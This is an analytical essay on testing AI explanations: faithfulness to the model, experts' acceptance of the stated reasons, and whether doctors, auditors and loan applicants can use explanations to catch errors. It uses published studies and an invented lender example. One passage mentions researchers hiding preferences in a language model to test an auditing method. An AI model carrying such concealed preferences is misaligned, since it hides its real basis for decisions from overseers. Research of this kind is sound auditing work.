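A low alignment score doesn't show whether the explanation or the model is at fault. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a model rated a pneumonia patient as low risk because she has asthma, and her doctor objects. The hospital can remove asthma from her record and run the model again, several times if its output varies. If her predicted risk stays the same, the explanation has probably misdescribed the model, so it should be rejected. In that case, the doctor's objection is not evidence against the prediction.

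If her predicted risk rises, the explanation is correct that the model treats asthma as protective. The doctor is then objecting to the model, which is unsafe for deciding whom to admit. Replacing the explanation with a more conventional one would make things worse, because patients with asthma would still be sent home and nobody would know why.

Before concluding that the model is at fault, though, the hospital should check whether the problem is only the wording. The hour of a blood-test order means nothing to most doctors on its own, but they would understand that staff ordered the test outside the routine round. Both describe the same factor, so the clearer version improves alignment without hiding anything. The criteria may also be wrong, as they could be for low-risk sepsis patients.

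If specialists still object to a reason that is clearly worded and accurately reflects how the model made its decision, either the model needs to be fixed or independent evidence needs to show that the reason is sound for that decision.

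## Testing whether people can use an explanation

An applicant may read a loan notice that describes the model correctly and cites only reasons a credit analyst would respect, and still not notice that the lender used a wrong figure. Tests of faithfulness and expert alignment can't reveal this problem because they don't include the person who has to act on the explanation.

### What each recipient should be able to do

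A refused applicant can use an explanation if it helps her find an error or challenge the decision with some chance of success. An auditor can use one if it helps detect a fault in the model. A doctor or loan officer should follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways to fail at this, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Someone who accepts everything an accurate system suggests will usually be right, but only because the system is usually right.

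To test any of these abilities, the tester needs cases with a known right answer, and usually has to plant the errors.

| Recipient | Task | Comparison group | Outcome measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Read a refusal notice and a credit file, which may contain a planted error, and decide whether to challenge the refusal and on what grounds | People who get the lender's current notice, or a refusal without reasons | Share of planted errors found, and share of sound refusals challenged |
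| Professional | Decide cases with advice from an AI system, some of it wrong | People who see the same advice without the explanation, and people who get no advice | How often they follow right advice and, separately, how often they override wrong advice |
| Auditor | Examine several models, some with a planted fault | Auditors who can run the same models but see no explanations | Share of faults found and correctly named, and false alarms about sound models |

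False alarms matter because an explanation can make people more suspicious without helping them tell wrong decisions from correct ones. Suppose 100 applicants have a wrong credit limit on file and 100 have a correct one. With the old notice, 20 of the first group and 10 of the second dispute the limit. With a new notice, 50 and 40 do. Applicants catch 30 more errors with the new notice, but they also make 30 more groundless complaints.

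Many published experiments lack something needed to test whether people can use an explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians made predictions about lung cancer patients, first alone and then with a model's output and SHAP explanations. Their accuracy on one prediction rose from 57% to 65%, but nobody saw the output without the explanation, so the output alone may have caused the improvement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so it couldn't measure whether people override wrong advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, the wrong advice always came with the same chest X-rays, which may have been harder to read than the others. A better design varies which cases come with wrong advice from one participant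 to the next.

It is also useful to compare real explanations with false ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If people decide equally well with scrambled explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

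In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a widely used division of these tests into three kinds. Application-grounded tests have the intended users do the real task, such as nurses responding to sepsis alerts on a night shift. Human-grounded tests give people, often laypeople, a simplified task. Functionally grounded tests use no people and score the explanation by a formula, as infidelity and T-FIX do.

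Tests without people are inexpensive and can rule out explanations that misdescribe the model, but they can't show that an explanation will improve anyone's decisions. Simplified tasks can also mislead. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) warns that asking people to guess a model's output may favour a different explanation from the one that most improves their decisions. Planting errors in real tasks could hurt someone, so a simulation is a reasonable compromise. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a simulated intensive care unit with invented recommendations, including dangerously high and low doses, and four types of explanation written for them.

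### Explained advice is more persuasive, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues noticed that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations only where the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one of these studies, people working alone correctly classified hotel reviews as genuine or deceptive 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people helped by the AI 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to follow it improves their results, but letting the AI decide alone would improve the results more.

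The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

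This average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the recommendation tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong. Explanations seemed to help a little when the AI was wrong about book reviews. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, so they may have learned to distrust the AI whatever it showed them.

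*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured following and overriding AI advice separately. In the experiment, 240 people each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars in German listings were reasonable. They had advice from GPT-5.1, which was correct for 12 of the cars. Half the participants also read an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
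| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The small fall in overriding could be chance, but the rise in following is statistically significant. Overall accuracy combines the two rates:

accuracy = *q* × (rate of following right advice) + (1 − *q*) × (rate of overriding wrong advice)

Here *q* is the share of cases in which the AI is right. With *q* = 0.75, accuracy rises from 62.4% to 65.4% when people see explanations. If people behaved the same way with cars that the AI judged correctly only a quarter of the time, accuracy would fall slightly, from 47.5% to 46.9%. An improvement in overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that people have become better at catching errors. Even with explanations, participants scored lower than the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the advice.

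Mishra and colleagues also showed some people separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. These people followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The effect appeared when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more likely to be right when they agreed. A display that adds apparent confirmation can therefore make an error harder to notice, although in a real system, two assessments that agree may well be more reliable.

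Other research has mostly found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans among the more reliable. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlighted image regions. The last increase wasn't statistically significant.

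### Why ratings are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than planting errors. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 63% of participants rated the AI's assistance on the logic questions useful when it came with an explanation that adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 45% when they saw only the confidence. Adding the explanation did not make their answers significantly more accurate.

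*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who reported more trust in the AI followed its advice more, but the correlation was moderate (*r* = 0.425), so trust ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show whether the advice people followed was right. In the same study, people who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report slightly less trust. A company that selects explanations by their trust ratings could therefore discourage the checking that professionals are supposed to do.

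Ratings can reveal that a notice is unreadable or that doctors resent a display, so they are useful for rejecting an explanation early. But a good rating doesn't show that anyone can use the explanation.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Bansal and colleagues tested mistakes that are ordinary by laypeople's standards. The more serious worry in medicine is a systematic fault that a trained reader ought to recognise. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would recognise such a fault in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

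Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI to establish a baseline. They diagnosed six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the image regions the model had relied on. Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

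| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but the clinicians still did much worse than they had without AI.

The fault was visible in at least some of the heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, perhaps because they didn't know how to read the heatmap. A highlighted collarbone shows which part of the image the model used, but the reader has to work out that the model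 is estimating age.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing auditors, but not very close. The clinicians were asked to diagnose patients, not to judge whether the model was sound, and each saw only three biased predictions. An auditor who knew that some models had faults and compared heatmaps for 50 patients might have spotted the pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues tested an automated method by hiding preferences in a language model, then counting both the hidden preferences the method found and its false alarms. A regulator could run the same test on its own inspectors.

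### Trials in which explanations helped

In several recent trials, people made better decisions when they were given explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

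When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard output. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The model was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, at 80% against 75%. That difference could add at most five points to radiologists' accuracy, so the reasoning probably also made correct diagnoses more convincing. In cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

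The trial also shows that the format matters. A third group of radiologists saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, which resembles normal clinical practice. When the top suggestion and its justification were wrong, they still followed the suggestion 80% of the time, although a list of alternatives might seem likely to encourage doubt.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations modelled on dermatologists' own criteria. Seventy-six dermatologists classified 16 images as melanoma or a harmless mole. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of image, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw the features and regions behind it. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But everyone saw the images with the prediction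 alone first and with the explanation later, so a second look may account for some of the gain. Giving half the dermatologists the explanations first would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of a second look.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports that explanations also improved laypeople's performance. The study randomly assigned 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal without AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study of clinicians that included both correct and incorrect recommendations and found better overall performance with explanations. Its measure combined following correct advice with rejecting incorrect advice, so the improvement could again have come mostly from clinicians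 following correct advice more often.

The most encouraging result comes from explanations that people can check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the steps and results behind them. Compared with no explanation, citations seemed to make people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. The participants were judging claims, however, not making decisions about patients or loans. A reader can check a cited figure against its source, whereas a heatmap gives a doctor no separate evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia.

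### Whether applicants can contest a decision

Experiments that give laypeople a refusal notice and count their successful challenges are hard to find. Most of the available evidence comes from legal experts and from arguments about what an applicant would need.

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a questionnaire that nine legal experts completed about explanations of an automated credit decision, and on six follow-up interviews. The explanations included SHAP contributions and examples of similar applicants who got a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and saw problems with using them to exercise legal rights. If legal experts struggle, many applicants probably will too, but a study of nine experts can't show how many.

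*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman whose lender refuses her a loan for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She may understand both reasons, but to contest them she would need to check her data, find out whether a change would alter the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The paper proposes a right to submit altered inputs and see the new decision, without access to the model's internal workings.

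A counterfactual in the notice supplies one such result, but doesn't necessarily give her grounds for a challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, where the applicant accepts the decision and changes her circumstances, from contestation, where she argues that the decision was wrong because she would have repaid the loan. "You would have qualified with an income of £45,000" is advice about recourse, but it becomes useful for a challenge if she earns £45,000 and the lender recorded £30,000. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites critics who doubt that laypeople could use even a good explanation, because interpreting one correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field.

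A lender could test much of this before sending a notice. In the earlier four-factor example, the wrong credit limit made the applicant's utilisation look high, but the notice named only delinquency and inquiries. The lender could give a few hundred volunteers that file and a sheet of the applicant's true details. Some would get the original notice and others a version with the recorded credit limit and the statement that lower utilisation would have led to approval. If many more people in the second group found the error, without disputing more of the correct files, the longer notice would be better for helping people find errors.

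Contesting a decision takes more than finding the error, so a reviewer who doesn't know which notice each volunteer received should judge whether the volunteer's written challenge would justify reopening the case. The test should also include refusals where the data are correct but the reason is questionable, such as a high rate of defaults in the applicant's neighbourhood, because applicants can't find that problem by checking their own files.

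### Fit to the model and fit to the world

In their October 2026 study of fake product reviews, Naveed and colleagues propose a broader way of judging explanations. They argue that an adequate explanation must make the system's decision procedure intelligible and checkable ("model-fit") and connect the decision to evidence people can recognise and assess ("world-fit").

In one of their explanations, part of the reason for calling a review fake is that the writer first describes the product as a Christmas present for a daughter and later as a birthday present for a son. A shopper can confirm this contradiction by reading the review, so the explanation has some world-fit. To test its model-fit, someone would have to remove the contradiction and see whether the system still called the review fake.

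The researchers asked participants only to rate written explanations against highlighted words for six reviews, and didn't test whether people could use the explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written explanation, the averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. The preference is strong, but satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so most people seem to have given one general verdict several times rather than judging separate qualities.

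The comparison also involved two classifiers, since ChatGPT wrote explanations for its own classifications while the highlighted words explained a separate model's. ChatGPT was prompted to produce a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so high ratings for trust and persuasiveness aren't surprising. It had also classified every review correctly, so nobody had a chance to reject a wrong answer. The data therefore show that shoppers preferred these written explanations to highlighted words, but not that the explanations were faithful or improved anyone's decisions.

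The participants' comments give the proposal some support. Many treated an explanation as an account of both the review and the AI's reasoning, without separating the two, which is a good reason to test both kinds of fit. It also suggests that someone who confirms the contradiction about the presents may believe they have confirmed how the AI works. The doctor who checks the fever in the invented sepsis case makes the same mistake.

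Naveed and colleagues call for paired tests of whether an explanation is consistent with the model and whether people can contest a decision. Researchers could extend this study by explaining a single classifier in both formats, adding reviews that it gets wrong, and recording what participants decide.

### What follows for human oversight

*From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) notes that the AI Act requires human oversight but gives no technical guidance on how to make a system explainable. A provider that only adds a heatmap would find it hard to argue that it has met this duty, because the experiments show that people can see an explanation and still accept most of the system's errors.

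Better evidence would be the share of planted errors that trained staff catch under normal working conditions, when the errors follow a long run of good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

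Telling staff to override the AI more often won't solve the problem. Participants in the used-car experiment overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice with a wrong answer. A bank that counts overrides as proof of oversight could be rewarding mistakes.

Changing when people see the advice doesn't reliably help either. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared immediate advice with several ways of delaying it, such as showing it only on request, and found no significant improvement in overall performance. People who asked for advice were especially likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations that link to checkable evidence look more promising, but they need testing on real professional decisions.

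Explanations are still needed even when they don't help staff catch a system's errors. An applicant's right to know why a lender refused her doesn't depend on whether loan officers get better at overriding scores, and an auditor may be able to use an explanation that a busy doctor can't. But these results weaken the argument that a risky system is acceptable because a person reviews its output. If staff catch only four in ten planted errors, the provider and the hospital or bank should assume that about six in ten real errors will reach patients or applicants. They therefore need to find faults before deployment and avoid using the system for cases it is known to misjudge.

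## Reaching a verdict on an explanation

An explanation will often pass some tests and fail others, and whoever has to reach the verdict may be tempted to rely on the tests that it passed. That is harder to do under a procedure fixed in advance:

1. Name the recipient and what they need the explanation for.
2. Write down what the explanation claims, precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
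3. Choose the tests and pass marks before producing any explanations.
4. Sample real decisions, including plenty of borderline ones.
5. Run the model, expert and user tests separately.
6. Have someone independent repeat them.
7. Keep a record of the model version, the settings, the sample and every result, including the bad ones.

Judging an explanation starts with who receives it, because people need different things from an explanation. Krutský and colleagues match properties of explanations to the people who use them. Someone subject to a decision mainly needs to understand the explanation and see what would change the outcome. An organisation considering whether to deploy a system needs explanations that stay stable and that it can compare with what its experts know. Both need the explanation to be faithful.

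The pass marks have to be set before the explanations are produced, because test results depend on settings that nobody can prove are right. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, found that ordinary changes to these settings could move an explanation method from last place to first. They suggest ranking methods under many settings instead of one.

It also helps to put some meaningless explanations through the same tests, because passing a test proves very little if they pass it too. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 measures to nine real explanation methods and three dummy ones, such as random highlighting.

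### An invented lender with 1,000 refusals

In this invented example, a lender refuses 1,000 applicants in three months, 200 of them borderline, with scores just over the threshold. Its model uses eight factors, and a tool based on Shapley values picks two of them as the reasons in each notice.

The lender decides that the notice's main purpose is to help applicants find errors that affected the decision. For each notice, it writes down the claim that changing the two named factors to the values of a barely approved applicant would lower the score more than changing any other two. To allow for near-ties, a notice passes if the drop is at least 90% of the largest drop for any pair. Eight factors make 28 pairs, so the lender can check all 1,000 notices with 28,000 runs of the model.

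The other tests need people, so they use samples. Three outside credit analysts read 100 borderline notices and 100 others. A notice passes if at least two analysts accept both reasons as specific and relevant to repayment. For the user test, 800 volunteers each get a notice, the credit file and a sheet of the applicant's true details. For 400 of them, the file contains an error in one of the two factors that affect the score most. The other 400 get files without errors. Half of each group get borderline cases.

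| Test | Pass mark for each group | Borderline (200) | Others (800) | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: notices whose claim is true | at least 95% | 68% | 97% | 91.2% |
| Expert: notices the analysts accept | at least 90% | 97% | 95% | 95.4% |
| User: planted errors found | at least 60% | 52% | 68% | 64.8% |
| User: correct files disputed | at most 15% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The last column weights each group by its real size. For the expert test, this is 0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 95% = 95.4%.

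The notices for borderline applicants are inadequate, even though the analysts liked them slightly better than the rest. Most applicants far above the threshold had a record of missed payments, which raises the score whatever else is in the file. Those just above it often had both a short credit history and high utilisation, and the tool underrated the combined effect of the two, as in the earlier four-factor example. Volunteers who got one of these borderline notices looked for the error in the wrong place.

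The analysts' approval can't outweigh this. The lender had also shown them 100 notices with two factors drawn at random. Only 6% of these passed the model test, but the analysts accepted 91%, enough to reach the pass mark. All eight factors are respectable reasons for refusing a loan, so the expert test could show that the notices gave acceptable reasons, but not that they gave the actual reasons for the refusals.

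The lender should stop using the tool for these notices and send corrections to the 64 borderline applicants whose notices were false. It should also correct the 24 false notices in the other group, although that group passed. The pass mark determines only whether a method can stay in use. Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to be wrong about 5% of its applicants, so the lender needs to correct any notice it knows to be false.

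The lender can easily repair the notices here, because it has already run all 28 pairs and can name the one that lowers the score most. But the new notices will pass the model test automatically, so that test will no longer provide independent evidence. The lender should check the new notices against a second reference case and repeat the user test on new refusals.

Other conflicts need different fixes. If the notices were true but the analysts rejected the reasons, the lender would have to examine the model. If only the volunteers had trouble, better wording might be enough.

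### What an average would have hidden

If the lender had combined the results into one number, the notices would have passed. The averages for all 1,000 applicants on the first three rows are 91.2%, 95.4% and 64.8%. Their mean is 83.8%, which is above the 81.7% mean of the three pass marks. The notices would still have passed if only 85% of them had been true.

Averaging over applicants can be similarly misleading within a single test. The volunteers found 64.8% of the errors overall, above the pass mark of 60%, but that figure doesn't show how well they did on borderline applicants.

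Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, avoid averaging errors for this reason. They first set the largest error they would accept in a single explanation, *γ*, and then count how many explanations exceed it:

explainability loss = share of cases in which the explanation's error is at least *γ*

For example, one tool might be wrong about 5% of the cases near every applicant. Another might be wrong about 50% of the cases near one applicant in ten and never wrong for anyone else. Both have an average error of 5%, but with *γ* set at 10%, the first has a loss of zero and the second has a loss of 10%.

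Minimum scores are safer than weighted averages for reaching a verdict. If every property that Sovrano and colleagues consider mandatory under Article 86 needed at least 3 points out of 5, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would remain of the nine eligible methods, and Anchors would lose its second place. Sovrano and colleagues use weighted averages partly because all-or-nothing checklists are crude, and a developer choosing between methods may well want the partial credit that shows which one comes close.

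### When the explainer has something to lose

Unlike the invented lender, which wanted to know whether its notices were true, a real lender may prefer notices that nobody can challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc explanations can't serve their legal purpose when the two sides have opposing interests. They don't object to such explanations where interests align, as when developers look for faults in their own model.

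They argue that an explanation serves its purpose, helping someone contest a decision or do better next time, only if it is true. But a bank that expects a customer to use an explanation against it has no incentive to reveal how its model works. A complicated model also has no single true reason for its output, so several explanations are defensible. An outside examiner has no grounds for calling one more correct than another, so the bank can pick the one that suits it.

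There is good evidence that companies have this freedom of choice. On a standard set of German credit data with 20 factors, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. In their experiment, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision about the applicant. On medical data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ for a patient on whom they agreed. A company can therefore influence its explanations through ordinary choices of model, method, settings or reference data. Companies can also make explanations misleading on purpose, but they have this influence even when they don't.

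Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with access to the model doesn't need the company's explanations. She has to run the model to check them, and once she can run it, she can test its decisions for discrimination directly.

The weakest step is from "no single true reason" to "no correct explanation". A notice can be false even if a hundred different counterfactuals are true. Once the invented lender had written down what it meant by its two reasons, 88 notices turned out to be wrong, and anyone with access to the model would have found the same 88. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but they don't consider how much freedom the company loses when it has to state one claim in advance and use it for everybody. The company could no longer give each applicant whichever explanation was hardest to contest. It could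 still choose a claim that suited it in general, which is a good reason to have someone else choose the claim.

The claim that explanations are redundant holds at most for examiners. An applicant can't run the model, so the notice may be all she has. Even for examiners the claim may be too strong, because *XAudit* (2022) found that explanations could reduce the number of queries an audit needs, though the reduction varied greatly with the method. But it left audits with approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, and those are the explanations that Bordt and colleagues worry about.

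Part of the legal background has also changed. In 2022, before the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the paper could still state that the GDPR contained no general duty to explain. Its argument now seems most useful as a warning about enforcing that duty. A company shouldn't be free to choose its explanations case by case and also be the only one to check them.

### Who chooses and who checks

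Checking an explanation generally requires access to the model, so applicants can't do it by comparing the decisions and explanations they received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied an auditor who sees only that information, as a consumer group might. Halving the share of people whom a single explanation covers roughly doubles the number of decisions the auditor needs. That share can be tiny. In a theoretical example with 20 factors, a simple linear explanation was either wrong about at least a sixth of the cases it covered or covered fewer than one case in a billion. The proof doesn't extend to Shapley methods, and rules covering many applicants may be easier to audit.

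Cryptography can supply some of the assurance without that access. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a lender commits to a model before any applications arrive. Each applicant then receives a LIME explanation and a mathematical proof that the lender used this model and ran LIME correctly. In tests on neural networks, making the proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The lender and the applicant both contribute to the random numbers LIME uses, so the lender can't rerun it until a convenient reason ranks first. This addresses the worry about secret changes, but a correctly calculated LIME explanation can still be a bad one, as FinRegLab's test showed.

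It would probably be best to leave the model to the lender and have a regulator or an industry standard define "principal reason". The lender would run all the tests, and someone it doesn't control would repeat some of them. Private auditors could do this, but Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, in *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, mention the danger of a race to the bottom when companies hire their own. An authority could reduce this danger by drawing the sample for the repeated tests itself.

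A small sample can catch a serious fault. If 32% of borderline notices are false, an inspector who reruns 50 of them is almost certain to find some. If only 3% are false, a sample of 50 will contain none about 22% of the time, since 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

### What a rule could ask for as evidence

None of this will happen routinely unless a rule or standard calls for it. Nahar and colleagues tried writing such a rule in a study presented at FAccT 2024. For ten weeks, a student with a background in sociology and policy worked with a computer science student, each with expert advisers. After a week of reading, the policy student wrote a new draft every week. The computer science student tried to comply with each draft for models that predicted sepsis, heart disease or loan defaults, and often also looked for a terrible explanation that would still satisfy its wording.

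The early drafts were poor. One required the "confidence" of each output, and the engineers couldn't tell whether this meant the model's confidence, the explanation's or something else. Another limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, which was too short to say anything useful. In the sixth week, someone asked how a developer would make sure users didn't misunderstand the output. The team realised that they couldn't answer this with technical measures and that developers would need to test explanations on people.

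By the seventh week, a draft named the regulatory setting, the purpose and the different audiences. It called for plain language, an example of a good use of the system and an example of misuse. It is easier to specify what a document should contain than what should happen when somebody reads it, and the draft still didn't require proof that the explanations worked, even though the team had by then recognised the value of such proof.

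The team also found that its members could recognise bad explanations before they agreed on good ones, which they took as a hopeful sign for regulators. But the explanations that aroused suspicion were evasive, rambling or oddly short. A concise, confident notice with the wrong two reasons would have none of these faults, as the analysts in the invented example showed. The experiment involved one small team and no real product, and produced several usable drafts but no final policy. It is decent evidence that people can write a workable rule in a couple of months, but weaker evidence about what the rule should be.

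People who would have to comply with the EU AI Act also want something more specific. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 specialists in law, policy and AI and interviewed the eight who agreed, seven of them from private companies. The interviewees complained that the Act doesn't say what counts as interpretable, and several expected companies to respond with superficial explanations. They thought few firms had staff who could use the technical tools properly. They wanted explicit standards, separate rules for different industries, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out ways of complying under supervision. Eight volunteers can't represent the industry, but their prediction of superficial explanations is plausible, since a company that doesn't know how much is enough has little reason to pay for more than the minimum.

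Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap in the EU, but they are late. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) recommends leaving much of the detail to field-specific standards. These would specify when a system needs a simple model, when a post hoc explanation is enough, and which measures and test data to use. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, and some of those companies supported the project.

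Field-specific standards make sense, because a reference case that suits loans has no obvious counterpart in a sepsis alert. Schnurr also thinks that general information about a system's abilities and limits can usually satisfy the Act's requirement that deployers be able to interpret the system's output. Such information may be enough for a bank learning to use a scoring system, but it won't tell a refused applicant anything about her own case. A credit standard would be more helpful if it defined "principal reason", specified the reference case, and set a minimum result for each test.

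### When the explanation fails

If better wording or a better explanation method doesn't solve the problem, the lender can change the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models people can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be a copy of the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The invented lender could solve its problem with a model that only adds up the separate effects of the eight factors, because without joint effects, the two factors with the largest contributions are always the pair that lowers the score most.

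The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Schnurr and two of the eight interviewees treat this as a general trade-off, and Krutský and colleagues cite it as the main reason for choosing opaque models. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) measured the trade-off for consumer lending. They trained a complex model with over 500 inputs on the credit records of more than 200,000 borrowers. A simple linear model with a few inputs predicted defaults considerably worse. But that model was very simple, and a more sophisticated readable model, such as the graph-based kind used for pneumonia, might have lost much less accuracy. The loss has to be measured for each use, which a lender can do by training both kinds of model on the same data. If the loss is small, it is hard to justify giving applicants unreliable reasons.

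A lender that wants to keep its complex model can limit what it uses the model for. It could let the model approve applications but not refuse them, or exclude the 200 borderline cases from the model's decisions. Bordt and colleagues say that if a society won't give a company any discretion, it has to forbid opaque models for that use. A ban seems excessive for most lending, but it may be right where a false explanation could lead to someone losing their liberty.

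People then review the cases taken from the model, and they need the time and authority to reach a different result. The user trials suggest that a loan officer who sees the score first will tend to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. It would be better for the officer to assess the file and write down reasons before seeing the score. Reconsideration helps the applicant whose case is reviewed, but it doesn't fix the model for later applicants.

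The approach that differs most from the others is to regulate outcomes and worry less about reasons. In the study by Blattner and colleagues, the unrestricted complex model approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A simulated regulator then restricted the model using a short summary of its behaviour. When the summary covered the inputs that best described the model overall, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When it covered the inputs most closely related to differences between the groups, the gap fell almost to zero, and the model still predicted defaults well. Switching to the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point.

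This is a good argument for telling auditors what harm to look for, and it suggests that insisting on simple models can be a poor way to reduce disparities. But this kind of audit only works if somebody has thought of the harm beforehand. An audit of approval rates by ethnic group wouldn't have revealed that a hospital's model treated asthma as protective. A US regulator may also be able to do less with an audit's findings now that Regulation B has lost its effects test.

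An outcome test cannot replace the notice either. A lender could approve every group at the same rate and still refuse one woman because a card company had reported the wrong credit limit, and she needs to know that the limit affected the decision.

### Cost and the comparison with human decisions

Companies may object to the cost of this testing, most of which is people's time. The invented lender's 28,000 model runs would cost very little. The expert test would take 75 hours if each analyst spent five minutes on each of the 300 notices, including the random ones. The user test would take 200 hours if each of the 800 volunteers needed 15 minutes. This is a real expense for a lender with only 1,000 refusals, but it would recur only with each major version of the model or notice. Small lenders that buy the same system could share the user test, but each would still need to run the model test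 on its own applicants, whose files may contain combinations that are rare elsewhere.

Schnurr points out that shared standards would reduce the cost further because companies wouldn't each have to invent their own tests. The effort should also depend on what is at stake, so a shop that recommends shoes doesn't need a panel of analysts.

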